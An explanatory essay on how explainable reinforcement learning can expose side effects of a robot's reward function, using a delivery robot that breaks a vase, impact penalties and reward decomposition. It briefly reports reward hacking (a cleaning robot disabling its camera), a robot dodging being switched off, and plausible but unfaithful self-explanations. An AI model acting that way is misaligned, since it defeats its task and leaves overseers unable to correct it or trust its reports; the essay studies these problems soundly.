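# How explanations of a robot's learned behaviour can reveal side effects of its reward function

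## How rewards drive a robot's behaviour, and what it means to explain it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a robot or program learns by trial and error. Its designers write a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each state or action, and the robot learns whatever behaviour produces the largest total. A robot can collect a high total and still do damage if the reward function does not penalise the damage or penalises it too little. Researchers call such unwanted changes side effects. Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL), the study of methods that make learned behaviour and rewards understandable to people, offers some ways of finding them.

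### States, rewards and Q-values

In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018) reduce the problem to three signals that pass between a learner and its surroundings. The state is the information the robot uses to choose an action, such as camera readings, the battery level and a symbol for the parcel on board. The action is what the robot chooses. The reward is a single number that the robot receives afterwards, along with a new state. The cycle repeats until the task ends.

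In this scheme, the state must include everything about the past that affects the future. Designers choose what to include, and Sutton and Barto admit that such choices are "at present more art than science".

A policy is the learned rule that links states to actions. In symbols, $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$. The return is the total reward from some moment until the end of the task:

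$$G = R_1 + R_2 + \dots + R_T$$

Many systems discount this sum, multiplying each reward by a factor below 1 for every step of delay, so that early rewards count for more. The Q-value is the return that the robot can expect if it takes a given action now and follows its policy afterwards:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,G \mid s, a\,]$$

Once a robot has accurate Q-values for the best policy, it can act well by taking the action with the highest Q-value in each state. It doesn't need to predict which states will follow, because each Q-value already summarises the expected future reward in one number. However, this makes it hard to work out later what the robot expected to happen.

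Robots learn Q-values from experience. A common method, Q-learning, adjusts the stored value after every move, towards the reward just received plus the best Q-value available in the next state:

$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl(r + \gamma \max_{b} Q_{\text{old}}(s_{\text{next}},b)\bigr)$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $b$ is any action available to the robot in the next state, $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. A table holds the values in small problems, and a neural network approximates them in large ones, where even the engineers cannot directly read off why one action scores higher than another.

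Designers write the reward function, and the robot learns its behaviour from it. Sutton and Barto recommend that the reward express what the designers want done and leave the robot to learn how to do it. For example, a chess program that earns points for taking pieces might learn to take them even when doing so loses the game. They also treat the reward calculation as outside the learner, even when it happens inside the robot's body, because it defines the task and the learner must not be able to change it at will. For a robot that earns one point for each empty drink can it collects, they note that one might also want to subtract points when it bumps into things or when somebody yells at it. The reward function includes such penalties only if somebody thinks to add them.

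Rewarding a result and letting the robot learn how to achieve it often works very well. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two-legged robots that are rewarded only for forward speed and learn to keep their balance and walk with a regular gait, though no designer specified either. Side effects arise in the same way, because any behaviour that increases the total reward, or does not reduce it, can become part of what the robot learns.

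### A delivery robot and a vase

Take a robot that carries parcels across an office. It earns +10 for a delivery and −1 for each move, with no discounting. Two routes lead from the junction by the lift to the front desk. The short one takes 4 moves and always knocks over a vase. The long one takes 6 moves and harms nothing. The returns are

- short route: 10 − 4 = 6
- long route: 10 − 6 = 4

so the robot takes the short route and breaks the vase.

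Suppose every Q-value starts at zero, $\alpha$ is 1, and the vase is put back before each practice trip. The first trip down the short route gives its last move a Q-value of −1 + 10 = 9. The second trip gives the move before it a value of −1 + 9 = 8, the third gives the move before that 7, and the fourth gives the opening move 6. After six trips along the long route, its opening move has a value of 4. From then on, the robot compares 6 with 4 whenever it reaches the junction. None of these calculations includes the vase, whether or not the robot's cameras detect it, so the values would be the same for a plastic vase as for a valuable antique.

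The robot has found the best possible policy under its reward function, so more training would only reinforce its choice of the short route.

### Robots that keep learning

Most robots and game-playing programs stop learning when they go into service. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, call this "train-then-fix" and cite the Go program AlphaGo and the learned controllers of stratospheric balloons as examples. An adaptive robot keeps changing its policy through learning after deployment. Behdin and colleagues argue that designers should prefer adaptive robots wherever a reward signal is still available after deployment, because conditions change. They list four causes: the system's own actions change its surroundings; the surroundings also change by themselves, as when joints wear and friction shifts; situations arise that were absent from training; and the people in charge may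 change their goals.

Only a change of goals alters the reward function. The other causes can change the robot's behaviour while the reward function stays the same.

Suppose that a locked door blocks the short route during the delivery robot's first month. The best return available is 4, so the robot takes the long route and the vase survives. Then somebody unlocks the door. A robot with a frozen policy would keep taking the long route, but an adaptive robot that still occasionally tries unfamiliar moves will discover the return of 6 and soon break a vase on every trip. Anyone who approved the robot based on its behaviour in the first month would not have seen it break a vase.

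Systems of this sort already run on real hardware. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) had 16 two-armed robots work on eight tasks, including restocking groceries, brewing tea and mixing cocktails. A central learner used the robots' pooled experience to update one shared policy and one shared Q-function, and the fleet then received the new version. Average success reached 95 per cent, typically after a few hours of real-world practice. The reward was 1 for an attempt that ended in success and 0 for everything else. Such a sparse reward constrains very little about how a robot completes a task, so a gentle way of making tea and a rough one both receive 1 if they count as success.

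Rachum and colleagues recorded large changes in a simulated car's behaviour under a fixed reward. They trained the car on a four-lane motorway, with a penalty of 1 for a collision and, at each time step, a reward of up to 0.4 for speed and up to 0.1 for keeping right. Over the first million steps the car learned to slow down and move right, and its survival rate rose from 0.04 to 0.37, then to 0.85 by four million steps. After that it learned to speed up and crashed more often, because the reward for extra speed outweighed the collision penalties. Someone inspecting the car at four million steps would have seen a cautious driver. This was one deliberately slowed training run in a simulator, so it shows that such a reversal can happen but not how often it happens in deployed robots.

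### What there is to explain, and for whom

A request to "explain the robot" can mean several things. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and finds no agreed way to classify them. It sorts them by whether they aim to explain a whole policy (176 works), a single action (90) or a sequence of moves (13). Rachum and colleagues combine three surveys, including Saulières's, into a more detailed list and add recurring behaviour as a separate target. The table applies that list to the delivery robot and gives their counts.

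| Target | A question about the delivery robot | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| One action | Why did it turn left at the junction this morning? | 105 |
| One trajectory | Which moves on this trip decided how it ended? | 11 |
| The whole policy | How does it choose its routes in general? | 192 |
| The course of learning | Why did its route change last month? | 17 |
| The reward function | What is it maximising? | 3 |
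| A recurring behaviour | Why does it keep using the corridor with the vase? | none |

The methods for explaining single actions draw heavily on older work on classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories, and don't fit robots perfectly. Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz (2021), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI*, point out that a classifier treats each input as a separate case, whereas a robot reaches each state through what it did in the one before. The robot's choices also serve a goal, which bystanders may not know. Explaining a left turn only by the camera image therefore leaves out most of the reason for the turn.

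Some faults do not show in any single action at all. Rachum and colleagues imagine a music service that answers one request in ten with the same song, *The Final Countdown*. Each playing is unobjectionable, and only the pattern needs explaining. To make a pattern into something that a method can work on, they define a behaviour measure, any function $m(\pi)$ that turns a policy into a number, with higher values for a stronger tendency. For the delivery robot one could collect observations from the junction and average the probability of the short route over them:

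$$m(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim D}\,[\,\pi(\text{short route} \mid o)\,]$$

where $D$ is the stored set of observations. A value near 1 means that the robot nearly always goes that way. The measure uses action probabilities only and ignores consequences, so it counts turns into the corridor and not broken vases. Someone has to suspect the corridor first. Rachum and colleagues have so far only proposed how existing methods could explain such a measure; they have not built one that does.

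The count for the reward function is tiny partly because of how the papers are classified. Saulières treats readable reward functions as a form of policy explanation and names 14 works whose interpretability rests on the reward function alone. Several of these were meant to make learning faster or more reliable, and readability was a by-product. Still, the proportions look odd to someone searching for side effects, since hundreds of papers explain what a robot does and only a handful examine the reward function behind that behaviour.

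The audience for an explanation matters as much as its target. *A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025) lists six audiences, drawn from earlier work: developer, designer, owner, user, regulator and society. Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, observe that most XRL methods serve developers, who need low-level detail for debugging and verification, while non-experts need higher-level explanations they can act on. Legal rules such as the European Union's data protection regulation may also require explanations for fairness.

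Their own remedy is the counterfactual explanation, which presents a similar situation in which the program would have acted differently. They tested four ways of generating these explanations on a simulated bike-sharing scheme with five stations, and each found an alternative for 99 of 100 selected states. The slowest took about three minutes per explanation, which is a long wait for a user asking about something the system has just done.

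Side effects are difficult to explain in practice because each audience knows and needs different things. The developer can read Q-values and change the reward function, but may never have seen the office. The receptionist knows that the vase was a gift, but can't see the Q-values. A regulator would want to know whether the same thing happens in every building with such a robot. An explanation has to convey information from one of these people to another, but researchers have seldom tested whether their explanations do this. Of the 238 XRL papers in Saulières's count, 55 included a user study.

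### Explanations and plausible stories

An explanation may also satisfy its audience while having little to do with the robot. In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) deliberately built explanations that, they say, need not reflect how a program decides. They recorded 12 people thinking aloud while playing the arcade game Frogger, collected 225 pairs of actions and remarks, and used these to derive rules for generating typical remarks. They then trained a translation network to produce a suitable remark for each move of a game-playing program. The network matched the right rule 69 to 80 per cent of the time, depending on the map. People who compared three robots with identical behaviour found the one that gave these remarks more satisfying than one that only announced its moves or one that printed its utility values.

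A delivery robot trained that way on the remarks of human couriers might produce "I was watching out for the vase", because careful couriers say such things. Nothing in the robot's Q-values corresponds to that sentence. The rival explanation, "6 against 4", is less appealing but correct.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) defines faithfulness as the extent to which an explanation accurately reflects a model's internal reasoning, and separates it from plausibility, which only requires that the explanation sound right. The distinction matters more now that some robots write out their reasoning before they act. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) compared a driving model on 200 scenes before and after reinforcement learning. In scenes where the written reasoning stayed the same or got worse,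 the driving often improved. This is modest evidence because it rests on an annotator's judgements of a small sample, and Foutter and colleagues themselves call the link between reasoning and driving inconclusive. Their logical point is firmer. Reasoning can agree with the scene and the action at every step and still be a rationalisation, if the model computed the action in some other way.

Removing the object that an explanation cites can expose many such cases. Foutter and colleagues describe a car that changes lanes, with a fallen tree given as the reason. If that explanation is right, the car should drive straight on when the tree is removed from the image. Likewise, a robot in the office that had been watching out for the vase should move differently once the vase is gone, but the delivery robot takes the short route either way.

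An explanation can be easier to read than the printed number and, unlike the invented remark, still come from the robot's own policy. *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (2023) describes an experiment in which a robot advised people on whether to put on protective gear before entering a building. The robot represented its current policy as a decision tree. It used the path through the tree to explain its advice, and the changes since the last update to explain what it had just learned. People who received both explanations followed the advice more often and made more correct decisions than people who received only the explanation of the advice or no explanation.

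A faithful explanation can still be incomplete. Comparing 6 with 4 fully explains the delivery robot's choice, but it leaves out the vase. It also doesn't show where the 6 came from, since a delivery after four moves gives 6, and so would six free pick-ups worth one point each. In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) proved that no general method can recover the intended outcome after a robot has been trained conventionally. Designers have to collect the necessary information while the robot learns, for instance by keeping a separate Q-value for each named part of the reward.

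## Side effects, and what makes one unacceptable

A designer who keeps a separate Q-value for broken vases has already decided that broken vases matter. That decision requires some idea of what a side effect is, and researchers have proposed several definitions. Under all of them, breaking a vase that the robot could easily have gone round is a side effect. They differ on whether broken eggs, wet pedestrians and some well-known accidents with vacuum cleaners also count.

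### Definitions and awkward cases

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) traces side effects to reward functions that cover only one aspect of a large environment. Leaving the rest out amounts to valuing it at zero, so a robot may do serious damage for a tiny gain on its task. In the paper's example, a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room knocks over a vase of water on the way.

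Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, defines a side effect as a disruption of the environment that is unnecessary for achieving the objective. By this definition, a robot carrying boxes causes a side effect if it breaks a vase it could have walked round, but a robot cook doesn't cause one by breaking eggs for an omelette, because the task requires it. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, instead define negative side effects by what people want, as undesired effects that occur in addition to the intended ones.

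Breaking eggs for an omelette is normally acceptable under all three definitions, but for different reasons. Suppose the household was saving its last two eggs for a cake. Breaking them is still necessary for the omelette, so Krakovna's definition excludes it, while Saisubramanian and colleagues' definition would include it if nobody intended to use up those eggs. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* uses neither necessity nor preference as a criterion. It informally defines a side effect as any real-world change that a plan causes and the goal does not explicitly prescribe. Broken eggs always count, since the goal prescribes only an omelette, but calling them a side effect no longer implies that anything went wrong.

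Whether a side effect is unnecessary can depend on how the objective is stated. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a self-driving car that yields to pedestrians and obeys traffic rules, but drives through puddles at full speed and soaks people on the pavement, because slowing down would lengthen the journey. The pedestrians obviously don't want this. The car could slow down and still arrive, but if its task is to arrive as fast as possible, slowing down sacrifices part of that task. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues give their robot the task of getting from one point to another as quickly as possible, yet still call breaking the vase avoidable because going round it takes only a bit longer. Calling a side effect unnecessary therefore involves judging how much delay is reasonable.

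Two famous cases involve robot vacuum cleaners. ABC11's *Man shares horrifying tale after Roomba vacuum tracks poop across home* (2016) describes a family in Little Rock, Arkansas, who had set their Roomba to start at 1.30 a.m. Their puppy fouled the living room after everyone had gone to bed, and the Roomba spread the mess all over the house. The Irish Times' *South Korean woman's hair 'eaten' by robot vacuum cleaner* describes a 52-year-old woman who was napping on the floor when a vacuum cleaner sucked up her hair, apparently because it detected it as dust. Paramedics had to free her. Several accounts call that machine a Roomba too, but Crowe's *Fire Department Rescues Woman Attacked by Robot Vacuum* (2015) includes a correction from Roomba's manufacturer, iRobot, saying that the machine was not one of its models.

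Both accidents were undesired and unnecessary. They fit the account of Amodei and colleagues less well, because even a huge penalty for sucking up hair would not help a robot that mistakes hair for dust. Amodei and colleagues treat such failures separately, as distributional shift, in which a robot misjudges conditions unlike those it was trained in. Saisubramanian and colleagues deliberately count them as side effects. They even include self-driving cars in Boston that stopped for seagulls that would not move, although everyone wanted the cars to avoid obstacles. That seems to stretch the term, since a car that stays still has failed at its task and changed little else.

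Oregon State University keeps a public list of incidents like these. In three of its five entries for vacuum cleaners and cars, the machine did its job: the Roomba that smeared the mess, a Roomba that chipped paint off the bottoms of doors, and cars that swerved to find the centre of a faintly marked lane. An engineer who checked only for task completion would have passed all three. These machines may not have learned by reinforcement, so the incidents are evidence about the kinds of damage robots do, not about particular reward functions.

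For the delivery robot, a workable definition of a side effect is a change the robot makes to the world that is not part of its task and that the people concerned do not want. This is closest to Saisubramanian and colleagues' definition, and it does not specify who "the people concerned" are.

### Faults that resemble side effects

Robots also misbehave for reasons that call for other repairs, and asking whether more training would help separates some of them.

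| Fault | Example | Would more training help? |
|---|---|---|
| Side effect | The delivery robot breaks a vase on its shortest route | No, the route is already the best under its reward function |
| Reward hacking | A cleaning robot disables its camera so that it finds no messes | No, it already collects the reward |
| Goal misgeneralisation | A robot that trained where every front desk had a red lamp takes parcels to the nearest red lamp | Only in offices with lamps elsewhere |
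| Under-training | A robot loses points for collisions but hits the vase because it has barely practised | Yes |
| Unavoidable cost | A robot cook breaks eggs for an omelette | No, and nobody minds |

The camera example is from Amodei and colleagues. Reward hacking defeats the task itself. In that example the messes are still on the floor, whereas the delivery robot delivers its parcel. In goal misgeneralisation the reward function may be good, but the robot has learned to pursue something that happened to coincide with the goal during training.

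A robot can also cause damage while it is learning. A cleaning robot that tries putting a wet mop into an electrical outlet may do harm on the first attempt, before it can learn from a penalty. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) treat this as a learning problem, distinct from side effects, which they treat as a problem of reward design.

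Unavoidable effects can still be side effects if people mind them. When a rug covers the whole floor, no policy lets a robot push a box without dirtying the rug, so the users must accept the dirt, protect the rug or move the box themselves.

### Mis-weighted, omitted and unrepresented effects

Side effects also differ in how much we can learn about them from the robot's own numbers. The delivery robot's return was 6 for the short route past the vase and 4 for the long one. The vase can end up broken in three ways.

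A **mis-weighted effect** is one to which the reward function gives the wrong weight. Suppose the designers subtract 1 for a broken vase. The short route now returns 6 − 1 = 5, which is still more than the alternative's 4. Any penalty below 2 leaves the robot's choice unchanged. The simulated motorway car's collision penalty was similarly too small.

An **omitted effect** occurs when the robot damages something that its description of the world includes but its reward function leaves out. The cameras detect the vase and the state records whether it is intact, but the reward doesn't depend on this, so the returns stay at 6 and 4. Saisubramanian and colleagues give the example of a robot that can observe the scratch it has made on a wall but has no information that scratches are undesirable.

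An **unrepresented effect** is a change to something that the robot's state, its description of the world, does not include. If the state holds only the robot's position and the parcel on board, it is the same whether the vase is whole or broken, so no reward function defined on such states can penalise breaking the vase. The designers could penalise entering the corridor, but that would work only until somebody moved the vase. *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2021) simulates an unrepresented effect in which a box-pushing robot dirties a rug. The robot's state consists of two coordinates and whether it is pushing the box, and does not include the rug.

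The returns are 6 and 4 whether the reward function omits the vase or the state doesn't represent it, but the repairs differ. An omitted effect only needs a new term in the reward function, while an unrepresented one needs a new sensor or a new entry in the state before anyone can write that term. iRobot eventually made the second kind of repair with the Roomba j7+, which uses computer vision to detect solid pet waste, according to Popular Science's *The newest Roomba is finally smart enough to avoid pet poop*.

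### Penalising change in general

Nobody can write a term for every vase, socket and wall in advance. Several researchers have therefore tried to penalise disruption as such, without asking anyone what they value. Krakovna and colleagues give the general form in their 2018 paper. At each step the robot receives

$$r(s_t,a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

where $r$ is the ordinary reward, $s'$ is a baseline state for comparison, $d$ measures how far the actual state departs from it, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty.

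A robot penalised for changes from its starting state, the obvious baseline, has a reason to prevent changes that people make. In a simulated restaurant on a small grid, it takes a sushi dish off the conveyor belt so that a customer cannot eat it. Using a world in which the robot never acted as the baseline avoids this, but can lead the robot to undo its own work. A robot rewarded for rescuing a vase from the end of the belt puts it back afterwards, because the vase would have broken if the robot had never acted.

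A third option, the stepwise baseline, compares each action with doing nothing for that one step. This removes both incentives but can miss delayed harm. If a robot drops a vase from a tall building, by the next step the vase is already falling and will break whether or not the robot acts. Simulating the future after each action detects this kind of harm, but in 2020 Krakovna and colleagues found a case that this method handles badly. A robot has to open a door to go to a shop, and the wind will then knock over a vase unless the robot closes the door. The robot receives the penalty when it opens the door. Once it is outside, the vase will break by default, so the robot gains nothing by closing the door.

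"Doing nothing" isn't always harmless either. Amodei and colleagues point to a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box.

The measure $d$ needs as much care as the baseline. If it only checks whether the robot could still get back to the baseline state, breaking one vase costs as much as breaking a hundred. Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed instead, averages the loss over all states $s$:

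$$d(s_t;\, s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s} \max\bigl(R(s'_t;s) - R(s_t;s),\, 0\bigr)$$

Here $R(x;s)$ is how easily the robot can reach state $s$ from state $x$, and $|S|$ is the number of states. Suppose a delivery robot has ten possible positions and a vase is either intact or broken, which gives 20 states, ignoring the parcel. Suppose also that $R(x;s)$ is 1 if the robot can ever reach $s$ from $x$ and 0 otherwise. Breaking the vase makes the ten intact states permanently unreachable, so $d$ = 10/20 = 0.5. The short route then returns 6 − 0.5β, and the robot prefers the long one when β exceeds 4.

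The same calculation shows two limits of general penalties. First, if the robot's description of the world leaves out the vase, there are only ten states, all still reachable, and the penalty is zero. A general penalty can therefore cover effects that the reward function omits, but only if they involve things in the robot's description. Second, the penalty does not depend on the vase's value, so it is 0.5 for both a plastic vase and an antique.

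Attainable utility preservation replaces reachable states with achievable goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, gave a simulated robot a set of auxiliary reward functions and penalised actions that changed how well it could do on them. In the version that Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, use, the reward is

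$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\bigr|$$

where $Q_i$ is the Q-value under the best policy for auxiliary reward $i$, $\varnothing$ means doing nothing and $\lambda$ is the weight. Surprisingly, random auxiliary rewards work, and five were enough in one of the 2019 grids. The penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses, because a robot that dodges being switched off keeps its ability to earn, and a penalty on losses alone would let it do so for free.

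The 2020 experiments used SafeLife, a game on a large grid of living and dead cells. In one task, the method caused 39 per cent of the side effects that an ordinary learner did and earned 111 per cent of the ordinary learner's reward. In another, it removed only about a quarter of the side effects. With a large enough $\lambda$, the program stopped moving.

The future-task approach, from Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper, rests on the thought that damage matters because somebody may want to use the same room for something else later. The robot earns an extra reward in proportion to

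$$\sum_i F(i)\,V_i(s)$$

where $F(i)$ is the probability of future task $i$ and $V_i(s)$ is how well the robot could do that task starting from state $s$. A broken vase lowers the sum, since nobody can put flowers in it. The unmodified version also made the robot take the sushi, so they filtered out tasks that would have become impossible anyway. The exact calculation then avoided every side effect in the grids where it could run, but it ran out of memory on the largest. A neural approximation left about one side effect per run there, compared with three for a robot without the extra reward.

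These results are good, but they come from very small environments. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) argues that impact measures are hard to apply outside simple settings such as grid worlds, because they need states that the agent can observe. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends attainable utility preservation to arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts the penalty weight during operation, but someone still has to choose the scoring function.

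### Who decides what is unacceptable

There is a reasonable case for judging harm from the state of the world. People have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so, as Amodei and colleagues argue, a random change is more likely to be bad than good. The success of random auxiliary rewards also supports this approach, because an action that makes one possible goal harder to achieve tends to do the same to many others. A general penalty on side effects is therefore a sensible default when nobody has asked the people affected.

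Loss of options is both too narrow and too broad as a definition of "unacceptable". A splashed pedestrian dries out within the hour and can still do nearly everything that was possible before, so a penalty on lost options would be very small. Krakovna concedes that people may care about effects that do not reduce future options. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, object that relative reachability may also penalise changes that people welcome. Even the SafeLife results depend on the researchers' choice of which effects matter. The side-effect score counts only disturbances to green cells, while one of the tasks rewards the program for removing red ones.

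Saisubramanian and colleagues' 2022 paper separates the two ingredients formally. One function gives the probability that a course of action in a given environment causes the effect, and another gives the penalty, which depends on the user's tolerance. For the delivery robot, let $p$ be the probability that a trip down the short route breaks the vase, and $v$ the vase's worth to its owner, in moves. The short route costs $4 + pv$ and the long one costs 6, so the short route is unacceptable when

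$$pv > 2$$

In the original example, $p$ is 1 and the office replaces the vase before each trip, so the threshold is crossed when the vase is worth more than 2 moves to its owner. If the robot hit the vase only once in ten trips, the threshold would be 20 moves. We can estimate $p$ by watching the robot, but not $v$.

One might still infer $v$ from other human behaviour. An intact vase in a busy corridor suggests that people have taken care to walk round it, and a method called inverse reward design treats the written reward function as evidence of what its designers meant. Such inferences can be useful, but they still estimate somebody's judgement. Here the receptionist loses a gift, while the company gains two moves per trip. Deciding whether a side effect is unacceptable therefore requires the judgement of the people who bear it, and the robot's operator cannot supply that judgement for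 them.

Penalising harm to absent people still leaves a trade-off between preventing harm and being helpful. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested software agents built on language models that did favours for one team at the expense of another that was not present. An explicit penalty cut the share of risky favours that had harmful outcomes from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent, but the agents also granted fewer favours, 70.5 per cent instead of 77.5.

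### What users say they will tolerate

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein surveyed people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and analysed 180 valid responses about a household robot and 180 about a self-driving car.

| Side effect | Willing to tolerate it |
|---|---|
| Household robot, for example spraying water on a wall while cleaning the floor | 76.66% |
| Car giving a bumpy ride by driving fast through potholes | 87.77% |
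| Car braking hard at stop signs | 57.22% |

Respondents tolerated side effects less as the effects became more severe. About half said that the side effects would not affect their trust in the system, but 34.44 per cent in the household robot survey and 42.78 per cent in the car survey said that their trust might suffer if nobody reduced the effects over time. Average tolerance was close to the middle of a five-point scale in both surveys, at 3.06 and 3.17.

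Many people were also willing to deal with the problem themselves. For the household robot, 74.45 per cent would put down a protective sheet, and 64.39 per cent of those would pay $10 for it. In the office, a person could likewise move the vase, which works even if the robot has no representation of vases.

These answers about imagined situations came from people over 30 on one website, and someone who accepts water on a wall in a questionnaire may feel differently about a wall in their own home. The respondents answered as owners and passengers, who get a clean floor or a quick journey in return, and the survey did not cover pedestrians' views of the puddles.

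## Splitting the robot's expected reward into named parts

At the junction by the lift, the delivery robot compares expected rewards of 6 and 4 and takes the short route past the vase. These totals don't show how much each part of the reward contributed. Reward decomposition keeps a separate Q-value for each named part, such as delivery or movement, so an engineer can see which parts favoured which route. The method can reveal that a reward function penalises damage too lightly, but only if the function includes a penalty for damage.

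### One Q-value for each part

In *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*, Erwig, Fern and colleagues have the programmer attach a label, called a reward type, to every reward in the code. Their example is a small game in which a player has 100 steps to collect fruit on a grid while lightning strikes at random. Collecting a piece of fruit adds 2 points, and being struck by lightning subtracts 1 and ends the game. The game has nine reward types, one for each of the eight fruit locations and one for lightning. Erwig and colleagues expect the labelling to be easy, because anyone who writes a reward function has already thought about the separate occasions for giving a reward.

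The total reward is then a sum over the types $c$, and so is the Q-value:

$$R(s,a) = \sum_c R_c(s,a), \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \sum_c Q^\pi_c(s,a)$$

Here $Q^\pi_c(s,a)$ is a Q-value that counts only rewards of type $c$. The second equation holds because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues prove in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) that it also holds when each part has a weight. Each part may depend on the state in any way, as long as the parts add up to the total.

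The delivery robot's expected reward for the short route is 6, made up of +10 for delivery and −4 for movement. For the long route it is 4, made up of +10 for delivery and −6 for movement.

The robot has to learn these parts together. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, compare three learning rules that differ in which next action the robot assumes when it updates a part. The rule they recommend finds the action with the highest total in the next state and uses it for every part:

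$$a^+ = \arg\max_b \sum_c Q_c(s_{\text{next}}, b)$$

$$Q_{c,\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{c,\text{old}}(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl(r_c + \gamma\, Q_{c,\text{old}}(s_{\text{next}}, a^+)\bigr)$$

An older rule, the hybrid reward architecture, calculates each part as if the robot will take whichever next action is best for that part. Suppose the designers subtract 1 for a broken vase, and the robot is one move before the junction. Under the older rule, the movement part is −5, based on the short route, and the vase part is 0, based on the long route. With the +10 for delivery, the parts add up to 5. Neither route gives that return, since the short one returns 10 − 5 − 1 = 4 and the long one returns 10 − 7 = 3. An engineer who looked at those parts would wrongly expect a quick trip and an intact vase.

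Juozapaitis and colleagues trained a simulated treasure hunter that played badly because of the same mistake. It stood directly below a treasure chest and kept walking into a wall until the game ended. Taking the treasure would have ended the game at once, and the gold-bar part of its expected reward was calculated as if a player who waited could still fetch some gold.

The third rule, which Erwig and colleagues used, updates every part using the action the robot really takes next, including the random moves it makes to explore during training. The parts therefore describe a robot that still makes random moves, so an explanation may show a risk of collision that the trained robot doesn't have.

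Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that, when a table stores the values, their preferred rule leads to the best policy and the correct value of each part. The proof doesn't extend to neural networks, although the network's errors fell almost to zero in the treasure game, where they could be checked against exact values. Learning many values is also harder than learning one. When MacGlashan and colleagues tried decomposition on eight simulated control tasks, a simple version did clearly worse than an ordinary learner until two technical corrections brought the scores level.

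### Comparing two routes

To explain why a robot preferred action $a_1$ to action $a_2$, Erwig and colleagues subtract one set of parts from the other. They call the result a reward difference explanation:

$$\Delta_c(s,a_1,a_2) = Q_c(s,a_1) - Q_c(s,a_2)$$

A positive number is a reason for $a_1$ and a negative one a reason against it. With the delivery robot's original reward function, the comparison looks like this:

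| Part | Short route | Long route | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | +10 | +10 | 0 |
| Movement | −4 | −6 | +2 |
| **Total** | **6** | **4** | **+2** |

The short route's Q-value is higher by 2, and the whole difference comes from movement. Delivery is the largest part of both Q-values, but it doesn't affect the choice because it is the same for both routes. Neither Q-value has a part for the vase, although the robot breaks it on every trip.

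Now let the designers subtract 1 for a broken vase:

| Part | Short route | Long route | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | +10 | +10 | 0 |
| Movement | −4 | −6 | +2 |
| Vase | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Total** | **5** | **4** | **+1** |

The robot still takes the short route, but an engineer can now see that its Q-values already include the breakage and that it takes this route because two saved moves outweigh one vase. If the vase was a gift to the receptionist, the penalty for breaking it is plainly too low. The table also shows that the threshold is 2 because the other parts favour the short route by that amount.

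Only a person who knows what the vase is worth can judge that 1 is too low. That person may also misread the −1, which is an expected value. A certain breakage at a penalty of 1 gives −1, and so does a one-in-ten chance of breakage at a penalty of 10. An engineer can look up the penalty in the code and work out the chance, but the receptionist has only the table and can't. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) partly fills this gap with a method that further splits each part by future time step and can predict events as well as rewards.

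The full list of differences gets tiring to read when there are nine or more reward types. Erwig and colleagues therefore proposed the minimal sufficient explanation, which keeps only enough advantages to justify the choice. Juozapaitis and colleagues added a matching set of disadvantages.

1. Let $d$ be the sum of all the disadvantages of the preferred action, ignoring their minus signs. The set MSX⁺ is the smallest set of advantages whose sum exceeds $d$.
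2. Take the smallest advantage out of MSX⁺ and let $v$ be the sum of those that remain. The set MSX⁻ is the smallest set of disadvantages whose sum exceeds $v$. These disadvantages are the reason why every member of MSX⁺ is needed.

If several sets are equally small, the explanation uses the one with the largest sum. In one position of the fruit game, moving right had four disadvantages compared with moving up, totalling 0.20, and three pieces of fruit totalling 0.22 were enough to outweigh them. For the great majority of action pairs in that game, a single reward type was enough.

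In the delivery example with the vase penalty, $d$ is 1. Movement alone exceeds this, so MSX⁺ contains only movement. Removing movement leaves $v$ = 0, which the vase's 1 exceeds, so MSX⁻ contains the vase. This means the robot took the short route to save moves, despite the vase penalty.

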